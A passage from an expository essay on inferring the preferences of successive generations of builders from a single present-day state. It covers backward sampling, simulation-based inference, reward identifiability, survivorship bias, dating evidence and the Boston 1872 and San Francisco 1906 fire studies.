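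Particle methods work best when evidence arrives along the way. If a map from 1800 shows a mill, we can drop most of the particles without one and copy the others. When the only evidence is the present state, we can't select among the particles until the end, and by then almost none of them match it. If each of 20 features independently has an even chance of ending up as we see it, about one particle in a million matches.

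Physicists have the same difficulty. *A probabilistic framework for irreversible kinetics* (2026) infers the earlier states of a simulated pattern-forming material from an exactly known final state and partial information about the start. The paper excludes two methods from this test because they build histories forward in time, and such a history reaches the known final state only if its starting point happens to lead there.

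Copying causes a subtler failure. After several rounds, thousands of surviving particles may descend from the same few particles in the first generation. Their estimates of what the first builders wanted will then match closely, but only by an accident of sampling.

### Sampling backwards from the observed state

We can avoid missing the present by starting from it. Kartik Chandra, Tony Chen and colleagues developed the most efficient published version of this idea for a single agent in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*. They wanted to explain how people can look at one picture of someone partway through a task and guess where that person came from and what they are trying to do.

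For each possible goal $g$, the method estimates the probability of finding the agent in the observed state $x$:

$$p(x\mid g)=\sum_{\text{paths through }x}p(\text{path}\mid g)\,\frac{1}{|\text{path}|}.$$

The first factor includes the chance of starting where the path starts, and is calculated by assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational. The second reflects the assumption that the picture was equally likely to be taken at any moment along the path, so if a path has ten states, the chance of catching the agent in a particular one is one in ten.

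An earlier method by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated agents from possible starting points and discarded every path that missed the observed state $x$. Chandra and colleagues borrow a solution from computer graphics. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene follows light rays backwards from the camera, because most rays followed outwards from the lamps would never reach it. Similarly, the algorithm simulates forwards from $x$ to the goal and backwards from $x$ into the past, so every path it generates passes through $x$.

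The backward half uses three techniques from graphics:

- *Importance sampling* favours earlier states that probably led to the current one, then corrects for the favouritism. If the sampler picks a predecessor half the time, but an agent there would have made the move only a fifth of the time, it multiplies the weight of that path by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
- *Russian roulette* decides when to stop. At each step, the algorithm ends the path with some fixed probability, say a tenth, and divides the weight of any path that continues by 0.9. The average stays correct even though some real paths are very long.
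- *Bidirectional tracing* helps when only a few starting points are possible. The algorithm simulates some paths forwards from those points, stores them, and joins a backward path to a stored one when they meet.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues used more than 300,000 samples per goal in a seven-by-seven gridworld. Chandra and colleagues report comparable results with ten, which is the basis for their claim of a 30,000-fold improvement. This figure counts samples, not running time, and it probably flatters the new method on that task. In their own version of the gridworld, with two possible entrances, discarding paths gave an average error of 0.063 with ten samples, compared with 0.026 for the new method. (The error runs from 0 to 1 and measures the distance from an estimate made with 1,000 samples of the new method.)

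The advantage is clearer on harder tasks. In one, a fire alarm interrupts someone who is spelling a word with lettered blocks. The observer sees the blocks left behind and has to infer the word and which blocks the person touched. The older method had an average error of 0.985 with ten samples, and sometimes failed to produce any usable path in 1,000. The new method's error was 0.358, which is much lower but still substantial.

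In each of three experiments, Chandra and colleagues asked 200 people to judge the same kinds of snapshots, and their answers correlated strongly with the model's. This supports the method as an account of how people reason, but it doesn't show that people would be right about a real stranger, let alone about someone who died centuries ago.

#### Extending the method to builders

To sample a succession of builders backwards, we would have to draw an earlier reward as well as an earlier state at each handover, and correct the history's weight for both. Small mismatches between the sampler and the model then multiply across generations. Suppose each generation multiplies a history's weight by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances. After eight generations, a small share of the histories holds most of the weight, and 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 1,700 equally weighted ones. After thirty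 generations, they are equivalent to about 12.

The sampler also has to work out which states could have come before each state. This is easy on a grid, where an agent came from a neighbouring square, but harder for a heap of stones, which could have been a barn or a wall. When Chandra and colleagues applied their method to a pole balancing on a moving cart, they had to train a neural network to approximate the physics in reverse. Lindner and Shah also used a learned model to simulate backwards, but went back at most ten steps because the errors compounded.

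Finally, the method goes through every possible goal, which is manageable for three gems in a gridworld but infeasible for 100 million sequences of rewards. Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling goals as well, and point out that this would still be valid with estimated probabilities because the estimates are correct on average.

No later method seems to apply backward sampling to agents who succeed one another. Chandra and colleagues include an example with two agents acting at once, where the algorithm infers who is the museum guard, who is the thief and which door is the exit, but they did not compare it with human judgements. More recent work on inferring goals mostly uses richer evidence than one snapshot. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) comes closest to a sequence of rewards, since it infers how an agent's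 goals, beliefs and rewards develop over time, but it starts from a series of images and reconstructs the action between each pair. *WoRD* (2026) infers a moving agent's destination from a stream of noisy measurements, and assumes that the obstacles and passages around the agent never change, although these are what builders change.

### Comparing simulated worlds with the real one

*Simulation-based inference* requires only an approximate match to the observed state. We draw a sequence of rewards, simulate the whole history, and compare the result with the real place using a few summary figures, such as the number of walls or the average width of a street. If the two are close enough, we keep the sequence. After many repetitions, the sequences we have kept approximate the posterior distribution over rewards.

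Shah and Krasheninnikov's basic scheme is to simulate what Alice would do under every possible reward and see which results are compatible with the room. They call this completely intractable and use it only to explain the idea. Summaries make the scheme more practical. Shah and colleagues describe their problem as an instance of inverse reinforcement learning from summary data, which Kangasrääsiö and Kaski studied in 2018.

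The method needs a believable simulator and believable models of the builders, though it doesn't need to run physics in reverse. *MARPLE* (2024), a benchmark for inference over long periods, shows how demanding these requirements are. One of its methods compares candidate agents by simulating each of them forwards many times. It learns each agent's habits from a record of past behaviour and uses the benchmark's own simulator as its model of the world. We have no such record for the builders of an old village, and no ready-made simulator of their world.

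The choice of summaries and of what counts as "close enough" can also make us confident in a wrong answer. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 plots have walls, and we assume that three generations built on each plot and that everyone in town always had the same attitude to walls. In the simulations, people who like walls end up with nearly 100 and people who dislike them end up with about 12, so neither attitude fits. If we accept any simulation within 40 walls of the real number, we keep almost every run in which people like walls and fewer than 2 percent of the runs in which they dislike them. Starting from even odds, we would be over 98 percent sure that the whole town liked walls, even though the townspeople may have disagreed. Before trusting the rewards we have kept, we should check whether any of them reproduces the place well.

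### When the model of the world is wrong

All these methods depend on knowing what happens when nobody intervenes. The dusty vase from Alice's room shows how much a mistake about this can matter. Suppose the system thinks dust appears only if somebody puts it there. It expects an owner who wants dust to add it with probability 0.9, and an indifferent owner to add it with probability 0.1. The system will then treat a dusty vase as nine-to-one evidence that the owner wants dust, when the vase is actually almost no evidence of that.

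More data makes this worse. If the system treats ten dusty vases as separate evidence, the odds rise to about 3.5 billion to one. The system can guard against this by allowing for doubt about the model itself. Suppose it gives an even chance that dust settles everywhere without help. Ten dusty vases are then only 1.35 times as likely if the owner wants dust as if the owner is indifferent, because the obvious explanation is that dust settles.

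Small errors about slow processes grow in the same way over many generations. For example, a stone bank might have a durability of 0.99 when we estimate it at 0.9. For simplicity, we assume that people who care about the bank always preserve it and that indifferent people leave it alone.

| Generations survived | Evidence of care with durability 0.99 | Evidence of care with durability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
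| 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 30 | 1.4 to 1 | 24 to 1 |

A mistake that inflates the odds by another 10 percent each generation hardly matters over one lifetime, but it leads to a strong and false conclusion after thirty generations. If we make the opposite error and overestimate how long thatch lasts, we will miss the work of everyone who patched the roof. Gradual changes can mislead us too, as when a ditch silts up and we infer that its owners preferred shallow ditches.

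Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that nobody can learn how the world works from a single state, so that knowledge has to come from elsewhere. Some of it is easy to get. Anyone can leave a clean vase in an empty room for a month to see how it changes, and engineers can measure how fast mortar weathers. But present measurements may be wrong for the past, since winters were colder in some centuries and a mason in 1650 mixed his mortar differently.

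## What a single snapshot cannot settle, and what evidence helps

Even a perfect model of weather and mortar would leave the builders' wishes uncertain, because many different reward functions can lead to the same observed state. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. A reward function can fail this test even for one living person whom we watch for as long as we like, and a snapshot of a place that many people built tells us far less than that. (The worked numbers in this section are illustrative calculations, not published results.)

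### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of a reward behaviour leaves undetermined. In a world with $n$ states and $k$ actions, specifying a reward for every combination of state and action takes $nk$ numbers. Knowing exactly how often someone chooses each action in each state gives us only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The remaining $n$ numbers, which correspond to the long-run value of being in each state, can take any values. We can therefore learn how much someone prefers one action to another overall, but not how much of that preference comes from the action's immediate reward and how much from what it leads to.

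Suppose villagers without a wall can build one or leave the ground empty, and villagers with a wall can keep it or pull it down. They discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per period and follow the Boltzmann rule. The table gives two possible sets of immediate rewards.

| | Build | Leave empty | Keep | Pull down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who like having walls | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People who like building walls | 7 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

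People who like having walls find building tiresome, but gain 1 from each period that starts with a wall standing. People who like building walls enjoy the work, hate demolition and get nothing from the wall itself. Both groups build at 57 percent of their opportunities and keep their walls 91 percent of the time, so we could not tell them apart however long we watched. A stranger who gave them finished walls would please the first group but deprive the second of the work it enjoys. The models in earlier sections avoid this ambiguity only by assuming that people care about the state of the world and that we know how tiresome they find building.

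The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. If we only want to know whether to leave the existing walls alone, both sets of rewards give the same answer. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a use of the data as safe if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. They also prove that anything we can compute from a policy leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the policy itself does. This applies to snapshots, because the builders' policies, the starting state and the dynamics together determine how likely each final state is. In the wall example, a policy consists of two probabilities, one for building and one for keeping. The probability of finding a wall at the end is a single number, and a snapshot is one random draw with that probability.

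A fixed reward can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that a complete record of how choices change as the end approaches can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the reward stays the same at every step, the available actions are varied enough, and we know the horizon and the value of the final state. Someone with one period left has little future to build for, so we can infer immediate rewards from late choices and then infer the rest from earlier ones. If the reward can change from step to step, the proof no longer works and we can again choose the long-run values freely. Letting preferences drift makes the model more realistic, but it gives up one of the few assumptions that could have identified the reward.

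### Builders who choose badly

All these results assume that we know how people turn wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the process that turns rewards into behaviour, including all its biases. Any reward function can then explain any behaviour if we choose the planner to match.

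The Boltzmann rule gives an option of value $v$ a weight of $\exp(\beta v)$. Since $\exp(\beta v)=\exp((-\beta)(-v))$, villagers who love walls and usually choose what they value most behave exactly like villagers who hate walls and usually choose what they value least. Observing them in other environments would not help, because both groups would behave the same way in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not justify rejecting the perverse village, however far-fetched it seems, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a couple of minus signs. They also list explanations that may be simpler than the true one, such as a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than these, but this part of the argument is weaker. Human motives are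 complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest description of the behaviour might still include the motives. The argument from minus signs doesn't depend on that conjecture. To rule out the perverse village, we have to assume something about people that observation alone can't supply, for example that they usually pursue what they want with moderate success.

With builders, the practical problem is that they may leave things as they are out of inertia, not that they act against their own preferences. In the wall example, people keep the wall with probability 0.88 whether they value it at −1 and face a removal cost of 3, or value it at +1 and face a removal cost of 1. An engineer can estimate the cost of labour and carting, but we have to guess how much any reluctance to change adds to it, and that guess determines whether we conclude that the family liked the wall.

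### More generations but no more data

Each added generation has its own wishes, habits and beliefs, while the observed state stays the same size. In the earlier examples, a site with 20 features had about a million possible states, and eight generations had 100 million possible sequences of rewards. Even if each sequence led to a single state with certainty, an average of 95 sequences would lead to each state. With sixteen generations, the average would be about 9.5 billion.

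Chance makes this worse, because the same sequence can lead to many different states. We can still use the drift model and the priors to judge some sequences more likely than others, but we have to check how much of our conclusion came from them. One way is to compare the probabilities before and after we look at the site. If a generation had a 70 percent chance of liking walls before we saw the site and a 71 percent chance afterwards, we have learned almost nothing from the site about whether that generation liked walls.

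### The same town from different histories

*Equifinality* is the case where different histories produce the same observed state. Suppose each generation builds a missing feature, such as a porch, with probability $b$. An existing porch survives with durability $s$, and nobody repairs or removes one. If a share $p$ of houses have porches, a share $sp$ keep them through the next generation. The remaining $1-sp$ have no porch, either because they never had one or because it collapsed, and a fraction $b$ of them build one. In the long run the share stops changing, so

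$$p=sp+(1-sp)\,b,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac{b}{1-s(1-b)}.$$

We visit a town where 80 percent of houses have porches. The table shows four histories that would produce this result. For the last column, we assume that building a porch costs 2 and that each generation considers only its own period.

| Durability $s$ | Building probability $b$ | Porches built by the latest generation | Porches at least five generations old | Value of a porch to its builders |
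|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% | +3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 50% | 3% | +2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 10% | 59% | +1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 1% | 95% | −1.2 |

If porches last one generation, 80 percent prevalence means people want them enough to keep rebuilding them. If porches have a durability of 0.99, the same prevalence could arise among people who slightly dislike them, because the few porches people build each generation last a very long time.

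Construction dates distinguish these histories. In the long run, the latest generation built a share of exactly $1-s$ of the porches, whatever the value of $b$. If every porch is new, durability $s$ is zero, and if about 10 percent are new, it is about 0.9. We can then calculate $b$ from the prevalence.

This works only if $b$ has stayed the same for long enough. With a durability of 0.99, a town that starts without porches takes about fourteen generations, or four centuries, to get halfway to 80 percent. If the building rate changed, even perfect dates can fit more than one explanation. Suppose we find 80 barns from the latest generation, 40 from the one before and 20 from the one before that. Each generation may have built 80 barns, with half of the barns collapsing every generation, or barns may never collapse and each generation built twice as many as the last.

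### Lessons from decorated pots

Cultural evolution researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because they also infer people's choices from the objects those choices left behind. Crema, Kandler and Shennan (2016), in *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data*, studied 5,804 pots from early farming settlements in the Merzbach valley in western Germany. The pots carry 36 types of decoration and come from eight successive phases spanning about 180 years. Crema and colleagues wanted to know whether potters copied decorations at random, preferred common ones (*conformity*) or preferred rare ones (*anti-conformity*).

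Two earlier studies used the same pots and reached different conclusions. One found more variety than random copying would produce and inferred anti-conformity. The other found that the mix of common and rare decorations fitted random copying well. Both reduced the data to summary statistics and assumed that the system was in equilibrium, which requires the potters' habits to have stayed the same for a long time.

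Crema and colleagues used simulation-based inference, running ten million simulations of each of three models and keeping the 200 closest to the real evidence. One model assumed equilibrium, another let the number of potters change, and the last also let their way of copying change between phases. The equilibrium model suggested weak anti-conformity, and the model with a changing number of potters suggested it more strongly. But both fitted models failed to predict the decorations in each phase. Several decorations had become steadily more common over the later phases. Potters who always prefer rare decorations can't produce that pattern, because a decoration loses its appeal as it spreads.

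The model with changing habits missed only three of the observed frequencies. It suggested anti-conformity in the earlier phases and conformity in the later ones. Some of this improvement comes from flexibility, since the model has separate settings for each phase and starts each phase from the decorations found in the one before. The ranges of plausible values also overlapped too much to rule out other explanations. The data gave little information about how often potters invented new decorations or how far back they looked for examples to copy. Crema and colleagues add that some decorations may have been more attractive than others, which their models did not allow for.

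Their analysis of changing habits needs data from at least two points in time, but a single undated snapshot provides only one. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* supports this from theory, finding that change over time is more informative about how people copy than the mix of variants at one moment. It also finds that a summary such as a diversity index can hide differences that the full frequencies would show. For a town, this means recording which houses have which porches, and when they got them, instead of just counting porches.

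#### Differences between places

Comparing places can mislead us too. Different barns in two valleys do not by themselves show that each community inherited its own preferences from its ancestors. Researchers who study apes also reason from differences between groups, using an argument called the method of exclusion. If a behaviour is common in one group and absent in another, and neither genes nor surroundings explain the difference, they infer that the animals learn it socially. Some go further and infer that the animals copy the details of what others do.

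Acerbi, Snyder and Tennie (2022), in *The method of exclusion (still) cannot identify specific mechanisms of cultural inheritance*, tested that further step with simulated apes that could not copy. The six simulated populations matched six real chimpanzee groups in size, and every ape could invent any of 64 behaviours by itself. An ape was more likely to invent a behaviour that was already common in its group, but it never learned the details from another ape. After 500 simulated years, some settings produced 38 behaviours that the method of exclusion would classify as cultural, the same number that a well-known study had found in real chimpanzees. When genetic and ecological differences were large enough, similar patterns appeared even if the apes had no influence on one another.

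Acerbi and colleagues stress that this shows only that differences between groups can't prove that real apes copy, not that apes never do. The same reasoning applies to the barns. The two communities may have inherited different wishes, or they may have wanted the same thing and had different timber. Only the first explanation supports a drift model in which today's farmers resemble their ancestors.

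### What survives and whose wishes it shows

Old features are a biased sample of what people built, because they tend to be the durable ones, which often cost more. Suppose 10 percent of the houses in a village are stone, with a durability of 0.95, and 90 percent are timber, with a durability of 0.6. After ten generations without repairs, stone houses make up 92 percent of the expected survivors. If 80 percent of the stone houses and 20 percent of the timber ones had a walled yard, then 26 percent of the original village had one, compared with about 75 percent of the survivors. We would conclude that the villagers valued enclosed yards, when this was mainly a preference of the few who could afford stone.

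If we know how durable each material is, we can correct for this by giving each surviving timber house more weight. After ten generations, one timber house would represent about 165 original ones. But with 90 timber houses at the start, there is a 58 percent chance that none survives, leaving nothing to weight. We would then have to infer poorer builders' wishes from other evidence, such as postholes, pollen or tax rolls, or leave them unknown.

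Later preferences also affect which features survive. If each generation pulls down what it dislikes, the features that remain reflect both what the builders wanted and what their successors were willing to keep. This makes old features better evidence of recent preferences and worse evidence of early ones.

Archaeologists who estimate past populations from counts of dated remains have names for these problems. *Human Paleodemography and Paleoecology of the North Pacific Rim* (2022) separates *taphonomic bias*, which comes from differences in preservation, from *sampling bias*, which comes from what researchers choose to date. It adds *creation bias*, which occurs when people start leaving more or less material per head. Creation bias matters for builders because a new preference for stone can look like population growth.

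Lost evidence also makes beginnings look too recent. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (2026) simulates people arriving in a region and hunting animals to extinction. With 30 dated sites, the estimated date of arrival has a median error of 486 years, compared with 58 years for the extinction. The first arrivals were few, so they left few sites, and many of those have disappeared. The oldest surviving wall in a valley is probably also younger than the first wall built there. Starting the model at that wall would then make the horizon too short, which hurt RLSP in every test.

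### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

#### Dates

Knowing when something was built can change our conclusion about a later generation. In the wall example with two generations, seeing an undated wall made it 68 percent likely that the second generation liked walls, assuming the two generations' attitudes were independent. If we learn that the first generation built it, the figure falls to 53 percent, because the second generation only had to leave it alone. If we learn that the second generation built it, the figure rises to 95 percent.

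With a persistence rate of 0.9, however, the two figures are 87 and 81 percent, and the older wall is slightly better evidence. An early wall suggests that the first generation liked walls and probably passed on that attitude. A late wall means that the first generation left the ground empty, which suggests that it didn't like walls. So a wall's date is useful only with a drift model, and a precise date will not settle an argument about persistence.

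Most buildings have no recorded date, so several research groups are trying to estimate ages from images. *OpenCity3D* (2025) used a model trained on images and text to score whether each of 19,349 Dutch buildings looked more like a "modern building" or an "old building". In four of seven cities, the ranking by apparent age correlated above 0.5 with the ranking by real age. That is good enough to sort streets roughly but not to assign a house to a generation. *Automated Building Heritage Assessment Using Street-Level Imagery* (2025) describes better results for a more limited task. A model by Sun and colleagues that sorts buildings into periods scored 0.83 out of 1 for those built before 1652 and 0.85 for those built between 1652 and 1706, on a measure that penalizes both missed buildings and false alarms.

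A model's accuracy on well-known buildings can be misleading. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) introduced a test with 55,546 images of buildings from 157 countries, with construction dates from 1001 to 2024. The model Gemini 2.0 gained 34 percent in accuracy on popular buildings, which suggests that it had memorised landmarks. It is least likely to have memorised farmhouses and buildings on back streets, which would tell us most about ordinary builders.

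Errors in dating carry over into our estimates of preferences. In the town with 80 percent porches and a durability of 0.9, 10 percent of porches are new. A classifier that is right 85 percent of the time for both new and old porches would label 22 percent as new. We would then estimate a durability of 0.78 and a building probability of 0.47 instead of 0.29. We can correct for this if we know the classifier's error rates, but those rates may be different in the town we are studying. Judging age by style can also make the reasoning circular. A model that does this will misdate a Victorian house built in a medieval style, and we would lose the evidence that Victorians wanted such houses.

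#### Many comparable sites

A second site helps most if its builders wanted the same things as the first site's builders but worked under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that the choices of two agents with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant, if the agents' environments or discount rates differ enough. For example, if every wall fell down after one period, the people who like having walls would build at 31 percent of their opportunities instead of 57 percent, because they would have each wall for less time. The people who like building walls would build at 98 percent of theirs.

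We would learn more from a village on soft ground, where walls keep collapsing, than from a tenth village on the same rock as the other nine. City fires and other accidents that change the cost of rebuilding provide similar contrasts. But the proof requires the builders' complete policies, and we would have only one outcome per site. It also requires the builders to share a reward. If the village on soft ground also had a different religion, we could infer little about the others from its behaviour. Neighbouring villages may also have copied one another, in which case ten similar villages could be much weaker evidence than ten independent decisions.

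We can't learn from extra sites whether people chose well or badly, because the village that loves walls would still behave the same on soft ground as the village that hates them but chooses against its own preferences.

#### Records of repair and demolition

Repair records help distinguish a roof that people maintained from one that survived by luck. In the earlier example of a thatched roof, people maintained it with probability 0.94 if they valued it and 0.38 if they were indifferent. The roof's survival through five generations favoured, by only 24 to 1, the view that all of them valued it, because some neglected roofs survive by chance. If accounts show that all five generations paid for repairs, the ratio rises to 94 to 1. If they show that one generation did no repairs, that alone favours the view that this generation was indifferent by about ten to one, even though the roof is still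 there.

Demolition records list things that no longer exist, so they restore some of what survivorship removed. They also help distinguish decay from deliberate removal. Suppose engineers estimate that 99 percent of stone porches are durable enough to last a generation, but only 90 percent survive. People must then be demolishing about 9 percent per generation, which is evidence that some owners disliked porches or needed the space. However, the records survive unevenly. An estate or a cathedral may have kept its accounts for centuries, while a cottager who patched his own roof had no reason to record it.

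#### Written reasons

A letter or a council minute can distinguish between motives that lead to the same action. The parish that dragged boulders onto its meadow may have liked boulders or wanted to stop its successors ploughing. From the boulders alone, we were 53 percent sure that it liked them. Suppose we find a minute in which the parish complains that the boulders are ugly. If a parish would write this with probability 0.8 when it disliked boulders and 0.2 when it liked them, the probability that it liked them falls to 22 percent. Written reasons can also show what people believed, such as whether users of lead pipes knew that lead was poisonous.

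Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity when each rules out some reward functions that the other allows. Words and buildings seem likely to complement each other in this way because they mislead for different reasons. Landowners may have claimed that a wall benefited the public when it mainly kept the public out, but the fact that they paid for it is evidence that they wanted it. Someone who never had the money to build may still have written down exactly what they wanted.

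Using words as evidence also requires an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A statement such as "we built this for shelter" is also behaviour, and it is consistent with the builders not wanting shelter if we assume they planned perversely enough. We have to assume that people usually mean what they write, while allowing for who they expected to read it. Historians make that judgement routinely, and for recent features we can also ask living people.

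### Checks that expose a wrong model

We can test a fitted model on data we did not use to fit it. Age profiles are well suited to this because they contain one number for each generation. With constant building and a durability of $s$, the share of surviving features that are $k$ generations old should be $(1-s)s^k$. For $s=0.9$, 10 percent should come from the latest generation, 9 percent from the one before, 8 percent from the one before that, and so on. If 40 percent of a town's porches come from a single generation a century ago, the assumption of constant building is wrong. The cause might be a fashion, a fire or a new law, and each would change what we can infer about the owners from their porches.

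*Highly diverse Bronze Age population dynamics in Central-Southern Europe* (2018) applies a similar check to radiocarbon dates from 1800 to 800 BC. It compares the observed dates with a curve that assumes all change comes from the gradual loss of older material:

$$n_t=5.726442\times10^6\,(t+2176.4)^{-1.3925309}.$$

Here $t$ is age in years and $n_t$ is the expected number of dates. On this curve, loss alone would leave about 23 percent fewer dates from 1800 BC than from 800 BC. The observed dates followed a very different pattern, and the study concludes that loss did not significantly affect them. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that loss can't be the whole explanation. Loss could still have changed the height of some peaks.

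The curve is a model, so it needs checking too. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (2016) uses the same correction, acknowledges that not everyone accepts it, and repeats the analysis without it. If we can't agree on how fast stone walls decay, we can repeat our analysis across the plausible rates and report which conclusions about the builders hold under all of them.

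A stronger check compares kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* (2020) compares radiocarbon dates with tree-ring dates, and both show the decline. An error in radiocarbon calibration could not produce the same decline in the tree-ring dates. But if both kinds of material survived poorly from the same period, both sets of dates could show a decline that didn't happen.

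We can also test the method on simulated histories. We choose rewards for each generation, simulate the town those generations would build, and check whether the method recovers the rewards from the final state. If it can't do this when every assumption is true, it won't work on a real town. Crema and colleagues say that their method still needs more testing of this kind. Some simulated builders should break the assumptions, for example by planning further ahead than the model allows, so that we learn how wrong the answers become.

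These checks cannot distinguish between models that predict the same evidence. If we know only that 80 percent of houses have porches, all four histories in the table pass. Dates rule out three of them if building was constant, but we still couldn't tell whether people like having walls or like building them until we found a place where the two preferences lead to different behavior.

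## How far real built environments lag behind their users

In the wall example, a generation that disliked an inherited wall usually kept it because removing it was too much trouble. We can see how strong this effect is in real towns if something destroys the old structures in one area and spares them next door, or if a place outlives the reason people settled there. Economists have studied both situations using tax records, insurance maps and censuses. Most of their estimates concern buildings, land values and population, and they show how much of a present town depends on what earlier people put there. (Figures given without a named study are illustrative calculations.)

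### Why cleared land is informative

Suppose an owner could put up a block of flats worth 10 more than it costs to build. On an empty plot, the owner builds it. If the plot already has a house that would still bring in 8 and would cost 3 to demolish, the owner keeps the house, because replacing it would leave only 7. Two neighbouring owners with the same aims and the same potential tenants therefore end up with different buildings only because one plot already had a house on it.

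Comparing burned and unburned land measures how much old structures limit what gets built later, provided the two areas would otherwise have developed alike. Keeping old buildings can still be sensible. A town can lag behind its users because nobody would build it the same way again, even though replacing it today would leave them worse off.

### Boston after 1872

In November 1872, a fire destroyed a large part of downtown Boston, when the city was growing fast and had few building rules. Hornbeck and Keniston (2017), in *Creative Destruction*, asked whether the old buildings had been holding back the city's growth. They used tax assessments, which valued land and buildings separately, to compare burned and unburned plots before and after the fire. In their online appendix (2016), they checked the assessments against 88 recorded sales and found that the two agree closely, though so few sales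 leave room for error.

By 1882, buildings in the burned area were worth about two-thirds more than they would have been without the fire. The estimate depends on which unburned plots we compare them with. The percentages below are converted from the logarithmic estimates in the appendix.

| Burned plots compared with | Building values in 1882 | Building values in 1894 |
|---|---|---|
| All unburned plots | 66% higher | 49% higher |
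| Nearby unburned plots | 59% higher | 30% higher |
| More distant unburned plots | 101% higher | 119% higher |
| All unburned plots, adjusting for location, road width and water mains | 34% higher | 4% higher |

The gap is smaller for nearby plots, as we would expect if their owners also improved their buildings once the burned area began to look better. Hornbeck and Keniston explain the whole episode through such spillovers. A new building makes the surrounding plots more valuable, but its owner pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. Owners therefore replace old buildings later than their neighbours would like.

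This can hold back a whole street. Suppose two neighbours each own a shabby building and can replace it for 10. A new building brings in an extra 8 if the one next door stays shabby and 12 if the neighbour rebuilds too. An owner who does nothing gains 1 if the neighbour rebuilds. Rebuilding alone loses 2, so by the Boltzmann rule an owner does it with probability 0.12. An owner who is sure the neighbour will rebuild gains 2 by rebuilding and 1 by doing nothing, and so rebuilds with probability 0.73. A fire can make owners sure, because everyone knows that the neighbours must build something. If we ignored the spillover, we would conclude from the shabby street that its owners cared little for new buildings.

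Land values provide a test of this explanation. By 1873, when much of the burned area still had no buildings, its land value had risen about 18 percent from before the fire, relative to the unburned area. Land just outside the burned area also rose in value. But when single buildings burned down in the years before 1872, the value of their plots did not change. The increase after the 1872 fire evidently came from the prospect of many owners rebuilding at once, rather than from the plots being empty. The American Economic Association's *How the Great Fire of 1872 helped Boston grow* (2017) reports that the fire added about $13 million to land values, slightly more than the $12 million value of the destroyed buildings.

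That total is less certain than the rise in land values because it depends on how far the spillovers reached. Two alternative formulas in the appendix give $16 million and $124 million. The larger figure requires spillovers to continue far beyond the plots in the data, so Hornbeck and Keniston prefer the lower estimates. They also acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from business that moved from other parts of Boston.

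Location raises a more serious doubt about the result for buildings. Most of the drop in the last row of the table comes from adjusting for distance to Post Office Square. If that part of town would have prospered without the fire, the adjustment is right and the fire had little effect on buildings by 1894. But the city created the square after the fire, on land in the burned district, so the adjustment may also remove some of the fire's effect.

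The evidence for 2012 is inconclusive. The basic comparison shows no clear difference in the combined value of land and buildings. After adjusting for the plots' values before the fire, the burned area appears about 78 percent more valuable, but also adjusting for distance to the two landmarks reduces the estimate to about 13 percent, well within the margin of error. Hornbeck and Keniston advise caution about inferring any long-run gain from these figures.

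### San Francisco after 1906

San Francisco's fire followed an earthquake and destroyed more than 28,000 buildings. In *Razing San Francisco*, Siodla (2015) measured the number of homes per acre of residential land on either side of the fire's boundary. By 1914, density in prominent residential neighbourhoods had risen by at least 60 percent in the burned areas relative to the unburned ones.

In his 2012 working paper of the same title, Siodla counted the homes on each city block from fire insurance maps drawn before and after the disaster. The comparison would be misleading if firefighters had chosen which kinds of housing to save. For most of the first day, the fire spread with the wind because the water mains had broken. It later stopped at obstacles such as railways, the bay and Van Ness Avenue, which was 125 feet wide and had expensive houses on its far side. Leaving out the blocks along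 the most doubtful stretches barely changed the results.

Burned blocks also had nearly twice the residential density of unburned ones before the fire. Density then rose by 97 percent on burned blocks and 57 percent on unburned ones. Burned blocks thus gained almost 19 more homes per residential acre than unburned ones, or 15 more after adjusting for neighbourhood, regulation and distance from city hall. Attributing all 19 to the fire assumes that both areas would otherwise have gained the same number of homes per acre. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the fire accounts for only about 11, by rough arithmetic.

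Density rose, but the number of homes in the burned part of the working paper's sample recovered to only a little over 80 percent of its earlier level. Housing's share of the land there fell from about half to about a fifth, while the vacant share rose from 9 percent to more than 25 percent. Siodla (2017), in *Clean slate*, finds that developers moved burned land out of housing and into other uses, and rebuilt far fewer single-family houses than other types of home. He infers that existing houses had been preventing the change. On many plots, owners seem to have wanted something other than housing, although the density figure alone could suggest that people wanted to fit more residents into the city.

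San Francisco's blocks kept almost the same outlines after the fire, even though the planner Daniel Burnham had finished a design for new streets and parks just days before the earthquake. The city carried out little of his plan, partly because of a strong commitment to private property rights. Boston's landowners also resisted most attempts to widen their streets. In a many-builder model, a fire removes buildings from the handover state but leaves property lines and much of the street plan. Comparing burned with unburned land therefore measures how strongly existing buildings constrain new construction within an inherited layout. It does not measure how long people would keep the layout if they could start again.

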